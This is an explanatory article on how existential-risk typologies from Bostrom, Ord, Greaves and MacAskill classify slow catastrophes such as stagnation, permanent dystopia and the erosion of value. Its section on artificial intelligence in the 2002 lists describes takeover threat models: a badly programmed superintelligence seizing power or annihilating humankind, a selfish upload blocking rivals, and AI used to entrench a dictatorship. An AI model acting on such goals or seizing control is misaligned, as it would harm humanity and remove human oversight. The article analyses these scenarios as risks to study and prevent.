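# Slow existential catastrophes: how typologies of existential risk classify stagnation, dystopia and the erosion of value

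## The four classes of 2002: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential, meaning the range of good futures still open to humanity and its descendants. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. The familiar examples, such as nuclear war, an asteroid impact or an engineered plague, are sudden. A slow catastrophe is an existential catastrophe that happens gradually, without any single sudden disaster. Technical progress might stop and never resume, a bad political order might become permanent, or competition might wear away most of what people care about.

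Nick Bostrom, then in Yale's philosophy department, introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks*, published in March 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. He sorted these risks into four classes: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Bostrom proposed a different set of classes in 2013, and the philosopher Toby Ord offered another in 2020, but the 2002 names are still used, often with meanings that Bostrom did not give them.

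### Earlier lists of catastrophes

Before Bostrom, other writers had listed catastrophes that could befall humanity, some of them slow. In *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, the German astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner (1973) tried to explain why astronomers see no trace of advanced civilizations elsewhere, partly by a series of crises that he expected technology to bring upon any civilization. Humanity, he thought, had just entered two of them, population explosion and self-destruction by war. Genetic degeneration would follow about a thousand years later, because medicine suspends natural selection while harmful mutations continue. Eventually there might be "irreversible stagnation". Growth in population, energy use and the exploitation of resources has to level off, and in the very long run every kind of progress carries some danger. A civilization that cares only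 about survival may therefore give up progress altogether. Von Hoerner feared that this halt could become irreversible if the civilization also breeds its members selectively.

Nobody has to die in that scenario. It is a slow catastrophe in the full sense, written down almost thirty years before the term "existential risk" existed. Bostrom does not cite von Hoerner, though the last two of these crises have close counterparts on his list.

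He does cite and praise the philosopher John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996). The engineer Ronald Bracewell reproduced Leslie's list of dangers in his review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996). Besides nuclear war and asteroids, the list includes poisoning by pollution, disasters connected with computers and "unwillingness to rear children", which comes first among the man-made dangers that people often fail to recognise. Reilly (1998), in *The Long View*, repeats Leslie's illustration that with Germany's birth rate, the human race would be extinct by AD 2400. This decline would be gradual, spread over four centuries. But Leslie's subject, as his subtitle announces, was human extinction, and a gradual process mattered to him as a way it could happen.

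In a 2000 Wired article that Bostrom cites, the computer scientist Bill Joy quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician turned bomber. Kaczynski imagines an elite in a world that no longer needs human work. The elite might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the mass of humanity died out. Or it might play the good shepherd and make sure that everyone had enough to eat and a wholesome hobby. A list of ways to go extinct can't settle whether the second future is a catastrophe. Bostrom therefore begins with the general account this question requires, of what makes an outcome terminal.

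### Scope, intensity and outcome

Bostrom describes the magnitude of any risk by its scope (the size of the group at risk), its intensity (how badly each member would suffer) and its probability (the best current subjective estimate of how likely the bad outcome is). He divides scope into personal, local and global, and intensity into endurable and terminal, which gives a grid of six cells. One can superimpose probability on this grid.

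| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom calls an outcome terminal if it either annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. Examples include death, permanent severe brain injury, a lifetime prison sentence and, on the local scale, permanent enslavement. The global terminal cell therefore included more than extinction from the start, since humanity as a whole might suffer the equivalent of a life sentence. An outcome is not terminal if recovery is possible. Bostrom therefore counts a world war with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, and a worldwide "dark age" that passes as endurable global risks, however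 horrible.

Bostrom defines the risks in this cell, existential risks, as those "where an adverse outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He does not explain why he wrote "outcome" rather than "event", but the grid suggests a reason. Scope and intensity measure how many suffer and how badly they end up, not how long the harm takes to arrive or whether it can be dated. A definition based on events would also exclude one of his scenarios, "technological arrest", in which the step to a more advanced form of life proves too difficult and humans never take it. Bostrom accepts the consequence that a failure to develop technological civilization would itself be an existential disaster.

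Unlike the outcome, the risk depends on what people know at the time. Some of the people who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still calls the first detonation the first man-made existential risk, because at the time there was some subjective probability that it would happen. By the same standard, a gradual decline can be an existential risk while nobody knows whether it is reversible.

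### Names and definitions

Bostrom explains in a note that the names have two sources. One is T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper". The other, which supplied all four words, is the title of a 1995 book by the philosopher of physics John Earman, *Bangs, Crunches, Whimpers, and Shrieks*. Callender (1998), in a review for the *Philosophical Review*, describes chapters on oddities that general relativity permits, such as singularities in spacetime, time travel and eternal recurrence. Bostrom borrowed the words but not the physics, so the names are a poor guide to his classes and readers have to rely on the definitions.

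Three of the four definitions use the idea of posthumanity, by which Bostrom means a society of technologically highly enhanced beings, with much greater intellectual and physical capacities and much longer lives, that humans might one day become. A bang is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life in a "relatively sudden disaster", either accidental or deliberate. In a crunch, something permanently thwarts humanity's potential to develop into posthumanity, "although human life continues in some form". In a shriek, some form of posthumanity does come about, but it is "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". In a whimper, a posthuman civilization evolves in a direction that leads "gradually but irrevocably" to one of two outcomes. Either the things people value disappear completely, or the civilization realizes them to only a minuscule degree of what it could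 have achieved.

| Class | Posthumanity | Pace in the definition | Scenarios on Bostrom's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Not mentioned | Relatively sudden | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology; nuclear holocaust; shutdown of a computer simulation that contains our world; badly programmed superintelligence; genetically engineered biological agent; accidental misuse of nanotechnology; physics disasters; natural disease; asteroid or comet impact; runaway global warming |
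| Crunch | Never reached | Not mentioned | Resource depletion or ecological destruction; a misguided world government or another static social equilibrium; "dysgenic" pressures; technological arrest |
| Shriek | Reached, in a narrow form | Not mentioned | Takeover by a transcending upload; flawed superintelligence; repressive totalitarian global regime |
| Whimper | Reached, then ruined | Gradual | Evolutionary erosion of potential or core values; destruction by an extraterrestrial civilization |

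Each list also has an entry for something unforeseen.

The crunches are the least exotic of the slow possibilities. If a cataclysm destroyed modern technology, the survivors might never rebuild it because the easily exploitable coal, oil and minerals were already gone. A fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might take over the world and use surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt; Bostrom compared this scenario to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Stagnation may not even require a world government, since many regions have gone for long periods without progress and many still struggle to build institutions that support growth. In the "dysgenic" scenario, less intellectually gifted people have more children over a very long time, until the species can no longer sustain an advanced society. Bostrom thought this unlikely because measured IQ had been rising for a century,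 and he expected genetic engineering and other developments to make the question irrelevant long before natural selection could have much effect.

Shrieks raise a different difficulty because their definition contains the word "desirable". Bostrom thinks his three scenarios would count as shrieks under most reasonable interpretations of the word. In one, a selfish upload (a mind transferred from a brain to a computer) makes itself vastly more intelligent than everybody else and keeps others from following, so the posthuman world might reflect the preferences of that one individual. Other cases depend more on the reader's values. If a large part of what makes a posthuman future desirable is that people now alive live to see it, then even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a shriek, because it would come too late for almost all of them without a breakthrough in life extension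 or the wide use of cryonics (the freezing of bodies for later revival). Bostrom notes that on this view the current death toll, which he put at 150,000 people a day, is part of a potentially existential disaster already in progress. He leaves the question of value open, and therefore also whether people dying of old age while technology advances counts as an existential risk.

### Which classes are slow

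Bostrom includes speed only in his definitions of bangs and whimpers. He defines crunches and shrieks as states of the world and leaves open how the world reaches them. A nuclear war could cause a crunch within weeks if the survivors never rebuilt, while dysgenic selection would take many generations. A shriek might follow from a sudden runaway in the intelligence of a single upload or from the gradual consolidation of an intolerant world government. Slow catastrophes can therefore be crunches or shrieks as well as whimpers.

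Bostrom classified at least one scenario by its pace. If hostile aliens with better technology attacked an intergalactic civilization in the distant future, he reasons, the civilization would be so large that conquering or destroying it would take a relatively long time, so the scenario is a whimper and not a bang. He also lists the collapse of the vacuum, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything in its path at the speed of light, as a bang if an accelerator on Earth sets it off but as a whimper if aliens use it against a civilization that spans galaxies. This classification fits the word "gradually" in the definition of a whimper. It fits the rest of the definition less well, because there the posthuman civilization itself "evolves in a direction" that ruins it, and a civilization that aliens conquer has not evolved into anything.

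The other whimper fits its definition much better. Competition among posthuman beings might favour those who waste nothing on the activities that people now value, or a race to colonize space might consume resources that everyone could have used. The process could take very long, but Bostrom thought it relevant to policy in his own time, since the outcome can be decided long before anyone suffers from it. Once such an evolution or race begins, it may be difficult or impossible to stop, so the only feasible protection may be to prevent it from starting.

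All whimpers presuppose a posthuman civilization, but retellings tend to omit this condition. *Existential risk*, a wiki entry by Bloom, Pace and colleagues on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes a whimper as a case in which humanity endures but achieves only a fraction of its potential. This leaves out both the posthuman civilization and the gradual pace, so it would describe a crunch equally well, although the entry's examples, such as a prolonged galactic war, do belong to the far future. Moore (2016), in a popular summary of Bostrom's paper, describes whimpers as collisions between humanity and long-term limits on its expansion, or on what it means to be human. He also reports that Bostrom is ambivalent about counting the exhaustion of the galaxy's resources as a whimper. In fact, Bostrom clearly excludes it, because humanity could by then have realized a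 good part of its potential, and such an ending may be the best that anyone can hope for.

The confusion no doubt comes partly from Eliot's line, since in ordinary English any feeble, drawn-out end is a whimper. In Bostrom's typology, a world that runs short of resources and sinks into permanent poverty is a crunch, and so is a human civilization that lets its science lapse permanently, however quietly.

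Gradual extinction before posthumanity fits none of the four classes. Suppose that Leslie's birth-rate scenario came true and the last human died around 2400, with nobody having become posthuman in the meantime. This would not be a bang, because there was no relatively sudden disaster, or a crunch, because human life does not continue, and shrieks and whimpers both require posthumanity. Yet it plainly meets the definition of existential risk, whose first half covers annihilation at any speed. Bostrom mentions the "gradual loss of human fertility" once, along with the buildup of air pollution and the loss of biodiversity, among hazards he left off the list of bangs because he thought them too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. He does not mention that a gradual extinction would not have belonged on that list anyway.

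### Artificial intelligence in the lists of 2002

Superintelligence, an artificial intellect far beyond the human level, is listed under both bangs and shrieks. In the bang, its makers give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind. They might, for instance, mistakenly make a subgoal its supreme goal. In one example, a system asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked. In the shriek, a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and carries out its faulty goals in a posthuman world. The engineering mistake may be the same in both cases, but Bostrom classifies them by what is left afterwards.

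The bang scenario with the calculating machine does not strictly fit the definition, because the machine is intelligent and originated on Earth, so Earth-originating intelligent life has not gone extinct. In a note to the list of crunches, Bostrom considers a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely, and doubts whether it could count as a "whimper" (probably a slip for "crunch", given where the note stands and how it continues). He says the superintelligence would have to be so limited that it did not itself count as some form of posthumanity, since otherwise the case would be a shriek. But if a superintelligence can count as posthumanity, then perhaps the calculating machine, which rebuilds the solar system, does too, and its takeover is a shriek even though no humans survive, a possibility Bostrom does not pursue.

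Machine minds also figure in the other shrieks. The transcending upload runs on a computer, and Bostrom suggests that a repressive world regime could arise if a small group controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. Machine minds could also speed up the main whimper, an evolutionary process that would otherwise be too slow to worry about. Biological evolution is slow because humans reproduce slowly, but uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly wherever resources allowed, and could redesign themselves without waiting for rivals to displace them. Bostrom thought the version common in the mass media, a conventional war between humans and robots of roughly human ability, was extremely improbable.

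Bostrom still wanted superintelligence early, because he thought humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and that it could help reduce the other risks. In his scenarios, machines do damage by seizing power, by serving those who seize it, or by out-reproducing everyone else in a posthuman economy. None of the four lists has a separate entry for the milder prospect in the passage Joy quoted, in which ordinary humans lose their work and then their importance while someone sees to their needs.

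## Deciding whether a slow decline counts as an existential catastrophe

Whether a gradual decline is an existential catastrophe depends on how much of humanity's potential it destroys, whether the loss is permanent and when the loss occurs. The answers are clear for an asteroid that kills everyone, because the loss is total and permanent and occurs on the day of impact. A decline that takes fifty years is harder to judge, because the usual definitions classify it differently and some don't specify when the catastrophe occurs.

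In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves compares four kinds of definition, which treat an existential catastrophe as extinction, a loss of value judged after the fact, a loss of expected value, or a loss of potential. (Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability.) In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already argued for the expected-value definition. Their test cases are mostly dictatorships that take over the world at a definite moment, so testing the definitions on a slow decline requires another example.

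Suppose humanity has a 60% chance of a future worth 100 units of value, and will otherwise survive in a condition worth 0, no better than extinction. Over fifty years, the chance of the good future falls by one percentage point a year, to 10%. Expected value falls from 60 units to 10, a loss of 83%. Yet the first year removes only 1.7% of the expected value, and even the fiftieth, when the chance falls from 11% to 10%, removes only 9% of what remains.

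These numbers make sense only if the decline could have stopped. If the chance was certain from the start to fall to 10%, then it was already 10% at the start, and whatever made the decline inevitable caused the whole loss. Such a catastrophe happens at a specific time, perhaps long before anyone suffers from it, as in Bostrom's scenario of an evolutionary race that nobody can stop once it has begun. A decline that people could have halted in any year but did not is harder to classify.

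### Extinction and hindsight

The simplest definition Cotton-Barratt and Ord discuss is an event that "causes the end of existence of our descendants". Greaves prefers "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", because extinction will come eventually anyway and being replaced by a worthy successor species need not be a loss. Humanity survives in the example, so there is no catastrophe under either definition.

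A definition that counts only extinction can also put a catastrophe at the wrong time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that controls the Earth for thousands of years, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano kills everyone. Under that definition, the catastrophe is the eruption, although most of the damage occurred when the regime took power.

Judged after the fact, an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Whether the decline in the example counts therefore depends on how history turns out. If the good future arrives against the odds, there was no catastrophe. If it doesn't arrive, the decline may still not be to blame, since there was already a 40% chance of failure before it began. Assuming that the decline never did any good, it made the difference in 50 out of every 90 histories that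 end badly. In each of those 50, one particular year tipped the balance, but nobody could ever discover which, because every year of the decline is equally likely.

Greaves raises a different worry about hindsight. Helping a stranger across the road can change which people are born, and so might lead to a permanent dictatorship a century later, but it seems odd to call the help an existential catastrophe. A definition could require the harm to be part of the event itself, but that would also exclude a global takeover, because most of the loss is spread over the centuries that follow. It could instead require a reasonably predictable connection between the event and the loss. Greaves points out that this is close to judging events by what one could expect from them at the time.

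### Expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of ...". Greaves adds that it must be the expected value of humanity's future, measured against immediate and painless extinction. She suggests 90% as the fraction but says that 50% would also be reasonable. The whole decline in the example loses 83% of this value, so it is a catastrophe by the 50% standard but not by the 90% standard, while no single year is a catastrophe by either.

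One also has to decide whose probabilities to use. Suppose people believed for fifty years, on good evidence, that their chance was still 60%, and then a commission published proof that it was 10%. Judged by their evidence, expected value would fall by 83% in a day, and the publication would count as the catastrophe. Greaves describes a similar case, "Secret lock-in", in which a dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent but only its inner circle knows. If the public found out, its expectations would collapse, although the discovery would do no further damage.

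To avoid this result, Greaves replaces conditioning (what should one believe on learning that the event has happened?) with counterfactual imaging (what would follow if the event happened?). Publishing a report would not cause the decline it describes, so on this version the report is only evidence of a catastrophe. Catastrophes that everybody already knows about remain difficult, because by year 51 the decline is part of the evidence and supposing that it happened changes no probabilities. She suggests judging such a case by the evidence people had beforehand.

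Greaves's alternative is to use objective chances, at the level of ordinary talk about human affairs, as President Kennedy did when he put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". On this version, an existential catastrophe occurs between two dates if expected value is lower by a large fraction at the later date. Greaves leans towards evidence and imaging, because it is unclear which level of description should supply the chances. For slow declines, though, the version with two dates has a clear advantage, because it does not require identifying an event.

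### Potential and permanence

Most writers on existential risk define it in terms of humanity's potential. Bostrom did so in 2002 and again in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where the loss must still be permanent and drastic. Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, without listing extinction as a separate case.

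If potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, it is 100 at both the start and the end of the example, so there is no catastrophe. Greaves thinks this reading fails even in starker cases. It implies that a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would leave humanity's potential intact. Strictly speaking, extinction would too, because a freak quantum fluctuation might bring everyone back.

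Potential might instead mean the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. The example would then involve a loss of potential if an irreplaceable resource were running out, but perhaps hardly any loss if people were neglecting institutions they could still repair. Greaves rejects this reading on the grounds that many of the scenarios that worry people are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects humanity to follow the best policy. Her objection is especially strong for slow declines, which often continue only because people fail to agree to stop them. She concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value.

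| Definition | Is any single year a catastrophe? | Is the whole decline a catastrophe? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No | None |
| Value, judged after the fact | Perhaps one decisive year | Only if it costs humanity the good future | The decisive year, which nobody can identify |
| Expected value, 50% threshold | No | Yes | A span of years |
| Expected value, 90% threshold | No | No | None |
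| Potential as the best possible future | No | No | None |
| Potential if humanity acts as well as it can | No, if it falls no faster than expected value | Depends on the cause | A span of years, if any |

The word "permanent" is also hard to apply, because a 10% chance of a good future remains in year 50. Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrate the problem with a regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. It seems wrong to deny that the regime's rise is an existential catastrophe, since people have every reason to avoid it. But if its rise counts as one and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent.

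By their own definition, the takeover is a catastrophe and the escape is a separate event, an "existential eucatastrophe", after which expected value is much greater than before. If the hope of escape disappears instead, that is a second catastrophe. A recovery from 10% to 60% would likewise be a eucatastrophe and would not cancel the earlier decline. This definition doesn't require a loss to be strictly permanent, but it keeps most of the reason for that requirement, because expected value already includes every chance of recovery. If people could easily reverse the decline, the expected value in year 50 would not have fallen to 10.

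### Counting the whole decline as one event

If a definition finds no catastrophe in any single year, the obvious fix is to treat the fifty years as one event, as people treat a war made up of many battles. This works at the 50% threshold, but it does not give the catastrophe precise dates. The full fifty years count as a catastrophe, but so do the first thirty-one, in which expected value falls from 60 to 29, and the last eleven, in which it falls from 21 to 10. The decline can even be counted as two catastrophes in a row, since expected value more than halves in the first thirty-one years and does so again, from 29 to 14, in the next fifteen. Difficulty dating a catastrophe need not mean that none occurred, since historians have similar trouble dating the fall of Rome and few conclude that it never happened.

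It is hard to say which events in a slow decline may be counted together as one catastrophe. Without some restriction, an epidemic in one decade and an unrelated failure of diplomacy in the next could be parts of the same catastrophe. The events need some connection, such as a common cause or a tendency for each to make the next more likely. Competition that erodes what people value would qualify, but a run of bad luck would not, even if it did as much damage.

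The repair does not help when nothing happens. Greaves finds it natural, though not obligatory, to count building the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet as an event and never building one as a non-event. Cotton-Barratt and Ord similarly find it awkward to speak of a catastrophe lasting for the billions of years in which life fails to arise on some planet. On this view, a civilization that merely never takes the next step has missed a eucatastrophe but has not suffered a catastrophe. Bostrom's 2002 definition does not have this gap because it refers to outcomes rather than events.

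For someone deciding what to do in year 20, the size of the loss matters more than the label. Preventing that year's fall would save one unit of expected value, a fiftieth of what preventing the whole decline would save, whether or not year 20 counts as a catastrophe or part of one. Giving priority to catastrophes but looking for them one year at a time is dangerous, because every generation of officials could correctly conclude that no catastrophe had happened during its time in office.

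### How large a loss is "drastic"

Bostrom's definitions give no figure for how large a loss must be to count as "drastic". Greaves thinks her own threshold should be somewhat arbitrary, because the concept is vague in the same way. The forum post *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* suggests that in practice people often use "existential catastrophe" for anything that locks humanity into a future with almost no value. By that standard, even losing 90% of the future's potential value might not count.

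The fraction of value lost also depends on the baseline used to measure it. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, offers figures close to his own views: an 80% chance that humanity survives this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future nearly worthless, and a future only 10% as good as the best feasible one if it does. On these figures, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best feasible value. Now suppose humanity became certain of getting the 10% future. It would lose nine tenths of the best feasible value, which sounds drastic, but it would still be slightly better off than it could have expected.

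Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) explain in *No Easy Eutopia* what such percentages mean. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. It is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between it and near-term extinction is better than getting that other future for certain. They call a future "near-best" if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one and "mostly-great" if it has at least 50%, but they see "nothing magical" about the 50% threshold, since going from 10% to 20% is worth as much as going from 45% to 55%.

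Many pleasant futures may fall below both thresholds. In their "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people live happily and freely at any time, nature recovers and bargaining replaces war. This future might still achieve only a small part of the attainable value, because a galaxy of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable than a civilization confined to one solar system, or because the inhabitants treat digital minds badly without realising that it matters. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against thinking of such a future as barren, since it could be far better than the present world while containing a tiny fraction of the possible value. If a loss counts as "drastic" whenever the future falls below half the value of the best feasible one, some utopias are existential catastrophes. MacAskill avoids this by reserving catastrophe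 for futures of roughly zero value and treating smaller shortfalls as a separate problem.

Futures worse than nothing raise a further difficulty. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a model which multiplies factors between zero and one cannot represent them. In the 60-to-10 example, if the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of 0, expected value starts at 20, falls by two units a year and reaches zero in year 10. The drop from 2 to 0 in that year removes all the remaining expected value, so that single year counts as a catastrophe by any threshold. After that, humanity's expected future is worse than extinction, and a threshold defined as a fraction of its value above extinction no longer makes sense. Taken literally, Greaves's formula would then count even a slight improvement as a catastrophe. She restricts her approach to views on which premature extinction is enormously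 bad and says that other views need a different benchmark.

### Maxipok and the line between good and ruined futures

Whether a slow decline counts as an existential catastrophe matters because Bostrom's maxipok rule depends on the classification. Under this rule, people who act out of impersonal concern for humankind should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom bases the rule on the number of people who could live in the future. If a billion people could live on Earth at a time for a billion years, he calculates, at least 10^16 lives of normal length are possible. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

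Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, accepted the importance of the long-term future but denied that the argument uniquely favours reducing existential risk, since other actions may also affect humanity's long-term potential. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group that published MacAskill's essays, develops the point with a hypothetical strong world government. The government would reduce the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would make civilization permanently 5% less valuable. If the future is worth 100 when civilization survives without the government, expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it. Under maxipok, the government is still preferable, because it makes survival more likely and a 5% loss is not drastic.

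Forethought divides the effect of any action into a part that comes from changing the probability of existential catastrophe and a part that comes from changing the value of the future if there is no catastrophe. In this case the first part is +1 and the second is −5, and Maxipok counts only the first.

The 60-to-10 example can be adapted to slow declines. Suppose that humanity is certain to survive, but the quality of its future falls from 60 to 10, by one unit a year. Expected value in each year is the same as in the original example. If a future worth less than 30 is ruined and any other is OK, then under maxipok only the step from 30 to 29 matters in itself. Earlier losses matter only because they bring humanity closer to that cutoff, and later losses do not matter at all.

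This problem does not arise in the original example because there are only two outcomes, worth 100 and 0. Forethought uses the term "Dichotomy" for the general assumption that possible futures cluster around either very high value or almost none, and that no action can produce a future in between. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk would be less useful if likely futures varied continuously in value. As a reason to expect two clusters, he suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations might "over time asymptote to the optimal track".

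Forethought replies that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid hearing the arguments. It also considers two other defences of Dichotomy. The first is that if there is a low limit on how good a future can be, most futures in which humanity survives might come close to it. But there seems to be no corresponding limit on how bad a future can be, so bad futures would still vary greatly. The second is that if the best use of resources is thousands of times better than any other, every other use might be nearly worthless. But different groups may divide space among themselves, and if a third of it goes to those who use it best, the future has roughly a third of the attainable value. Forethought adds that one should be uncertain about all of this, and that averaging a two-peaked distribution with a more even one usually gives some probability to futures of middling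 value.

A defender of maxipok might instead argue that the effects of anything short of an existential catastrophe disappear in the long run. Forethought objects that if even global dictatorships fade in time, this argument supports preventing only extinction, which would exclude most slow catastrophes too. Forethought thinks it at least as likely that some values or institutions will become effectively permanent this century as that humanity will go extinct.

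One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the forum version of the paper, objected that maxipok is a heuristic, which can be more or less useful but cannot be false. Bostrom did call it "at best" a rule of thumb. The same commenter proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most things that could permanently move humanity away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. Another commenter argued that rival governments can agree not to end the world more easily than they can agree on which values should shape it.

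The point about coordination seems to me the most durable of these, since it does not depend on how value is distributed.

The weaker Dichotomy may be true, but the commenter offers it as an intuition, and it leaves out cases like a society that slides gradually from good to mediocre. Instead of maxipok, Forethought recommends focusing on "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Each year of the 60-to-10 decline exceeds that threshold by a factor of at least sixteen, although no single year is an existential catastrophe.

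### Genocides and other survivable horrors

Some critics object to a high threshold on moral grounds. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that even the worst disasters of the past were, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In 2013 he observed that the world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust scarcely register on a graph of world population. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls it callous to exclude such events and says the bar is "too high to be a useful measure".

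Leaving a horror out of the category does not imply that its victims' suffering matters less, because the category concerns what happens to humanity's whole future. Many of the excluded horrors fall under another term. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković, who use "global catastrophic risk" loosely for anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people, all of them tortured throughout their lives, after which the world returns to normal. If there are enough victims, this is an existential catastrophe by the standard of expected value. A requirement of permanence would exclude it, but Greaves considers such a requirement in order to focus attention on the cases that arise in practice, and she does not suggest that temporary suffering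 matters less.

This answer defends the definition better than it defends maxipok, because a rule that puts existential risk before nearly everything else does rank harms, whatever the definition was meant to do. In the forum debate *Is existential risk a useless category?*, one participant cites a scenario by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström to show the danger that people might do active harm to reduce risk by a minuscule amount. Bostrom would presumably reply that maxipok is not absolute, since he grants that there are "moral ends other than the prevention of existential catastrophe". One can therefore accept his category without using it to decide what people owe to the victims of a genocide.

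A horror that humanity survives can still affect the long-term future. A genocide that helps a brutal regime entrench itself might lower the chance of a good future by a percentage point, as much as any single year of the decline from 60% to 10%.

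## Placing one scenario in the typologies of 2002, 2013 and 2020

The class of an existential catastrophe depends on the typology, because the typologies sort outcomes by different features. A civilization that loses everything of value through competition is a whimper in the 2002 scheme, a flawed realization in Bostrom's 2013 scheme, and an unrecoverable dystopia in Ord's 2020 scheme.

### The scheme of 2013

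Most writers on existential risk had discussed only extinction, so Bostrom drew up new classes to direct attention to the other ways humanity could fail. The first question is whether humanity ever reaches technological maturity, meaning capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A scenario counts as human extinction if humanity dies out before reaching maturity, and as permanent stagnation if humanity survives but never reaches it.

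If humanity does reach maturity, the scenario can still be a flawed realization or a subsequent ruination. In a flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", meaning that it can realize only a small part of the attainable value and nobody can feasibly correct this later. In a subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but later developments permanently ruin them.

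Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which includes anything from Earth capable of language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Intelligent machines could therefore continue humanity after the last *Homo sapiens* had died. He calls a civilization technologically mature if it could easily and quickly develop the most advanced technologies, whether or not it chooses to.

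The 2013 typology replaces posthumanity, the test Bostrom used in 2002, with technological maturity, and a civilization can reach one without the other. Suppose people live for 300 years and become far more intelligent than anyone today, but their technology then permanently stops advancing far below the maximum. They have become posthuman, so this is not a crunch under the 2002 typology, but it is permanent stagnation under the 2013 definition.

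Bostrom divides stagnation into three subclasses. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never regains it. In plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above the present level but far below maturity. In a recurrent collapse, civilization repeatedly falls and recovers. Bostrom calls this cycle never-ending, but admits in a note that it would eventually end in extinction. Any stagnant civilization that cannot leave Earth would also end this way, because the sun will make the planet uninhabitable in about a billion years. Such a civilization also fits the literal definition of human extinction, since it dies out before maturity. Keeping the classes distinct requires reserving "extinction" for cases in which dying out is what prevents humanity from reaching maturity.

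Flawed realization has two subclasses. In an unconsummated realization, humanity develops mature technology but never puts it to good use. Bostrom's main example is a world in which machines without consciousness have replaced biological intelligence. He adds worlds where minds are much less happy than they could have been, and worlds where minds are very happy but some other crucial ingredient is missing. In an ephemeral realization, humanity uses its technology well at first, but the good state is bound to degenerate. This might happen if humanity split into competing factions after missing its last chance to form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level.

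An ephemeral realization and a subsequent ruination can look the same, since in both a bad period follows a good one. They differ in whether the ruin was inevitable from the moment humanity reached maturity. A civilization with an even chance of splitting up is neither doomed nor safe, and Bostrom does not say how to classify it.

Bostrom thinks that people today need not worry about subsequent ruination, because they can influence what happens after maturity only by making sure that humanity gets there in good condition. He also considers such ruin improbable, because a disaster on one planet could not destroy a civilization with many self-sustaining colonies, few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers could foresee most threats. The cause of an ephemeral realization, by contrast, lies in the way humanity reaches maturity, which people may still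 be able to change.

### Slow extinction and the role of time

The 2002 scheme had no class for the gradual extinction of ordinary humans through falling birth rates. In the 2013 scheme it counts as human extinction, the same class as an asteroid impact, because none of the four definitions mentions speed.

Bostrom also changed his mind about extinctions that might not be bad. In 2002 he considered the possibility that people might one day become "illuminated" and stop reproducing. He thought this should not count as an existential disaster if it really were better not to exist, as Schopenhauer argued. In 2013 he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that some theories of value would regard as relatively benign. A peaceful, voluntary end to the human race would therefore count whether or not it was a mistake.

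Speed no longer appears in the definitions, but duration has become more important. In 2013 Bostrom added two wider levels of scope to his grid of risks. "Trans-generational" harms affect many generations, and "pan-generational" harms affect all or almost all future generations. An existential risk is now pan-generational in scope and "crushing" in severity, meaning it causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life.

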